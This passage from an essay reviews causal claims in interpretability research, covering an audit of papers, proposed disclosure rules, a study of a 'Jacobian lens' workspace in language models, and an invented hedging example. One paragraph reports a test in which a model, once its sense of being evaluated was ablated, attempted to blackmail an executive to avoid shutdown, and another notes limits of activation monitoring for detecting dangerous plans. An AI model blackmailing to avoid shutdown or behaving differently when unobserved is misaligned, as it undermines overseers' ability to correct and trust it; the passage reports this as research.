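Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders, who saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. They report that none of the 30 has a dedicated section on identification assumptions, and they call this their robust finding. But the coders could not tell from an abstract which sections a paper contains, so the evidence supports only the narrower claim that no abstract disclosed such assumptions clearly enough for a coder to record them.

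The coders also found the categories hard to apply. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ the rate expected by chance. On whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, the coders agreed 57 per cent of the time and $\kappa$ was 0.26, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 42 per cent of the time. On whether a validation score stood in for identification, they agreed on 77 per cent of papers, with a $\kappa$ of 0.43. The number of papers that made this substitution was 19 when Lin and Liu resolved every disagreement in the paper's favour and 26 when they resolved it the other way. They argue that the low agreement on disclosure strengthens their case, because clear statements of assumptions would have been easy to recognise. That may be part of the reason, but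 a vague coding rule would have the same effect.

Some of their descriptions of the audited papers are wrong. They say that *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues that popularised sparse autoencoders, examined GPT-2, but it examined a small one-layer transformer. They write that Wang and colleagues patched ten attention heads, although the circuit for indirect object identification has 26. They also fault Wang and colleagues for not addressing Makelov and colleagues' concern about parallel pathways, but the circuit paper came out first, and it reports finding backup heads.

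The audit's most consequential error is its record that Wang and colleagues included neither a test that could refute their claim nor a sensitivity analysis. Their search for sets of heads that violate completeness could have refuted the claim, and they reported that the result counted against it. Few papers in the field have tested their own claim as hard. The mistake doesn't affect the finding that none of the ten papers has a dedicated section, but it makes the audit's count of untested claims doubtful.

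### The disclosure rule

Lin and Liu want conferences to add five requirements to their submission checklists:

1. The abstract says whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the strategy that identifies it.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the authors test it, show how the conclusions change if it fails, or say what finding would count against it.
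5. The authors discuss what would be left of their conclusions if key assumptions failed.

Econometrics offers an example of how to state these limits. Econometricians who claim a causal effect state early on what they must assume to infer it from their data. Disputes continue, but critics can argue about a named assumption.

One objection to the rule is that interpretability is engineering and needn't meet the standards of causal science. Lin and Liu reply that authors can avoid the rule by describing their results without causal language. That would be harder than it sounds, because Lin and Liu count even "circuit" as a causal term. Another objection is that the field is too young for formal requirements. Their answer, which seems right, is that the rule doesn't impose a particular theory of causation, and that researchers who intervene on a model already rely on assumptions, whether or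 not they write them down.

A more serious worry is that the section would become boilerplate. Lin and Liu suggest that reviewers distinguish substantive statements from perfunctory ones, but busy reviewers may not. The fourth requirement, to state which result would prove the claim wrong, is probably the best protection because it is hard to satisfy with an empty sentence.

Authors also risk assuming something they could measure. Lin and Liu apply their rule to the circuit for indirect object identification and would have the abstract say that the causal claim holds under the assumption of completeness. Wang and colleagues had already found that assumption false for some sets of heads. Readers would learn more from the size of the violation than from a statement that completeness was assumed.

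### A strong title with many caveats

Neither survey follows a claim through a whole paper, from the title to the limitations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), is a good case because it has a bold title, extensive experiments and many explicit limits. The title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the human brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once.

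The researchers looked for activations that a model is disposed to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from a derivative. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, a small change to it alters the final layer's activations at that token and all later ones. The lens averages this effect over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

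Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, and then by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to score possible next tokens, gives a ranked list of words. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction associated with one token, such as "spider" or "ant".

The average is supposed to separate a general disposition to say a word from effects specific to one context. Because opposite effects cancel in an average, the lens can miss a direction that matters in every context. For example, if pushing along a direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the average is zero.

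The researchers define the J-space as the set of activations that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can build with positive weights. To exchange one concept for another, they put the two directions $v_s$ and $v_t$ into a matrix $V$, read off the activation's coordinates $c = V^{\dagger}h$ (where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse), and swap them:

$$h \leftarrow h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big),$$

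where $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. Everything at right angles to the two directions stays the same. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6.

Gurnee and colleagues tested five properties that the theory associates with a workspace.

| Property | What the researchers changed | Result |
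|---|---|---|
| The model can report the contents | Swapped the item it had chosen, such as a sport, for another | The new item reached the top five outputs in 88% of trials |
| Instructions can change the contents | Told the model to think about a concept, or to ignore it, while it copied a sentence | The concept appeared in the lens more often under "think", and almost never without an instruction |
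| The contents take part in reasoning | Swapped an unspoken intermediate step in 50 questions | The answer changed to match in 54 to 70% of trials, depending on the model |
| Many processes can use the same contents | Made the same swap, such as France for China, before different questions | The answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength |
| Routine processing doesn't need them | Swapped the language of a passage, such as Spanish for French | Answers about the language changed in nearly every trial, but the model mostly continued in the original language |

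Four of the rows report interventions on activations. The instruction test changed only the prompt, so it shows that instructions affect what the lens reads, but it doesn't show whether those contents affect anything else.

The researchers acknowledge that they succeeded in changing reports partly because they chose the directions for their effect on words. The evidence on reasoning is more impressive. For 90 questions, they estimated the direction of the intermediate concept without using the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent. When they held the concept's lens coordinates at their normal values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6 per cent, so most of its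 effect had passed through the J-space at a later layer.

The J-space never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance in whole activations beyond what random directions explain. This figure measures how much activations vary along certain directions, not how much of the computation happens there. The model also uses the rest of its activations. Removing the strongest lens directions reduced accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step to nearly zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

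### What the Jacobian lens authors claim and disclaim

Gurnee and colleagues write that they "do not claim that language models reproduce the full architecture" of the theory. A transformer has no obviously separate input processors and no recurrent loops within a single pass. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience. They say the lens captures the workspace "only approximately and incompletely", since it can identify only concepts that fit in one token and can't show how concepts relate. They also decline to say that monitoring the J-space would be enough to detect a dangerous plan, because a well-practised behaviour might bypass the J-space.

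These limits rule out completeness, and the definition of the J-space rules out a unique decomposition, since there are more lens directions than dimensions. The evidence about meaning is better than for most features. Swapping France for China can change the answers about the capital, language and continent to match, which is hard to explain if the direction only promotes the word "China". But matching answers appeared in 40 per cent of trials at normal strength, with countries doing best and number words worst, so the evidence is stronger for some directions than for others.

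Some sentences in the body of the paper are still too strong. After the experiment in which a swap replaced the model's chosen sport, the researchers conclude that the model's report "is determined by the contents of its workspace". The experiment shows that changing those contents usually changes the report, but other things could also influence it. A few paragraphs later, the researchers point out that the swaps don't show that the J-space is privileged, and they run the missing comparison.

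Another strong claim is that removing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of evaluation is sufficient to bring out a hidden misaligned tendency. The researchers base this on a scenario in which the model could blackmail an executive to avoid shutdown. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers ablated the lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it did so in 13 of 180, and the share of runs in which it said the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. The ablation clearly affected what it targeted, but the main text reports no comparison with ablating the same number of unrelated lens directions, so general disruption could explain some of the change in behaviour.

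The same researchers are more careful about a stranger result. When they told the model not to think about something, the word "damn" appeared in the lens in 82 per cent of trials, compared with 30 per cent for the model before its later training. They "tentatively" suggest that the model registers its own failure to suppress the thought, but say they haven't shown that the failure causes the word to appear, since the instruction itself might do so. A reader can design the next experiment from that caveat. Lindsey and colleagues' statement that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts is similarly useful. It gives readers a much better idea of what to expect from the method than "approximately and incompletely" does.

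### How a claim changes when others restate it

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the Jacobian lens and published their responses together. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a contribution from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. It also includes an essay by the neuroscientists who developed the version of workspace theory that inspired much of the work, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*

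Dehaene and Naccache use stronger wording than Gurnee and colleagues, whose work they describe. Where Gurnee and colleagues swap lens coordinates, Dehaene and Naccache write that the researchers "swap conscious contents", and they describe words in the lens as covert thoughts. This wording rests on a premise of their theory, that being conscious of something is nothing more than its having entered the workspace, and not on an additional experiment. If the premise is true and the J-space is a workspace, its contents can be called conscious, but a reader who rejects either claim can accept every measurement without accepting that description.

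Dehaene and Naccache note that the J-space is spread over ordinary units, whereas their theory predicts dedicated neurons, and that a transformer lacks the self-sustaining activity of a brain. In their abstract, they call for caution in drawing parallels with the human mind. They also pointed out that the draft they first read hadn't demonstrated ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace, and they described an experiment that would test for it.

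The published paper includes such an experiment, in which Gurnee and colleagues fed the model blends of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers the activation followed the proportions smoothly, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the network it settled near one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache added a note that the J-space switches to an all-or-none representation. But the activation as a whole also switched, and the J-space was only somewhat quicker to develop a sharp transition. The result fits the theory but does not show that ignition is special to the J-space. Even so, the objection was useful because it was precise enough for the researchers to learn which evidence was missing.

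The title of the paper on natural language autoencoders calls the verbaliser's texts "explanations", though "descriptions" would have fitted the evidence better. In the body, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do warn readers about confabulation.

### Rewriting one result

The wording of a claim can add a lot to the result it describes, as an invented example shows. Suppose a team studies why a language model hedges with phrases such as "I'm not certain, but". In a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, they find a direction $v$ at layer 14 that is active before many hedged answers. They delete $v$ while the model answers 1,000 English trivia questions, and compare the result with two control edits of matched size.

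| Edit at layer 14 | Answers with a hedging phrase |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Delete a random direction | 39% |
| Delete another dictionary direction, active on the same words | 36% |
| Delete $v$ | 22% |

The difference between the last two rows is 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 11 to 17. The team chose $v$ on separate questions, and the model's accuracy barely changed. The strongest sentence that this supports is:

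> On 1,000 English trivia questions, deleting direction $v$ at layer 14 lowered the share of hedged answers from 40 to 22 per cent. An equally large edit along another direction active on the same words lowered it from 40 to 36 per cent.

An abstract could shorten this to "deleting one direction nearly halves how often the model hedges on trivia questions" without losing much. The team may be tempted to make a stronger claim.

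*"The model represents its uncertainty along this direction"* is a claim about meaning. Trivia questions that the model is unsure about also tend to contain obscure names, and $v$ might respond to those instead. To see which property $v$ follows, the team would need questions with obscure names that the model reliably gets right and questions with familiar names that it gets wrong. They would also need to separate uncertainty from the hedging phrases themselves, for example by telling the model to answer bluntly. If $v$ stands for uncertainty, editing it should affect other decisions that depend on uncertainty, such as whether to look something up. The team should also be able to find errors, where $v$ is active on a question the model answers reliably and makes the model hedge needlessly.

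*"This direction accounts for the model's hedging"* is a claim of completeness. The team's own result contradicts it, because more than half of the hedging remains after the deletion. Even a fall to zero would show only that hedging depends on $v$, since other parts of the model might be just as necessary. To support the claim, the team would have to propose a circuit from the question to the hedging phrase and test it for faithfulness and completeness, using the tests Wang and colleagues used. Unless the circuit is small enough to test every set of its parts, the team could report only the largest violation of completeness they found and how they searched for it.

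"We have found the mechanism of hedging" is a claim of uniqueness, because of the word "the". To support it, the team would have to define what counts as a rival description and then look for one, by training dictionaries from other random seeds and searching for neurons with the same effect. Suppose another dictionary contains a direction $w$, nearly perpendicular to $v$, and deleting it also lowers hedging to 22 per cent. Deleting both would help to show how they are related. If the rate stays at 22 per cent, both directions may affect the same later step. If it falls to 5 per cent, they make at least partly separate contributions, and neither is the whole mechanism. If the team finds no rival, it can write that none of the other 16,000 directions it tested lowered hedging by more than 5 points, which another group could check.
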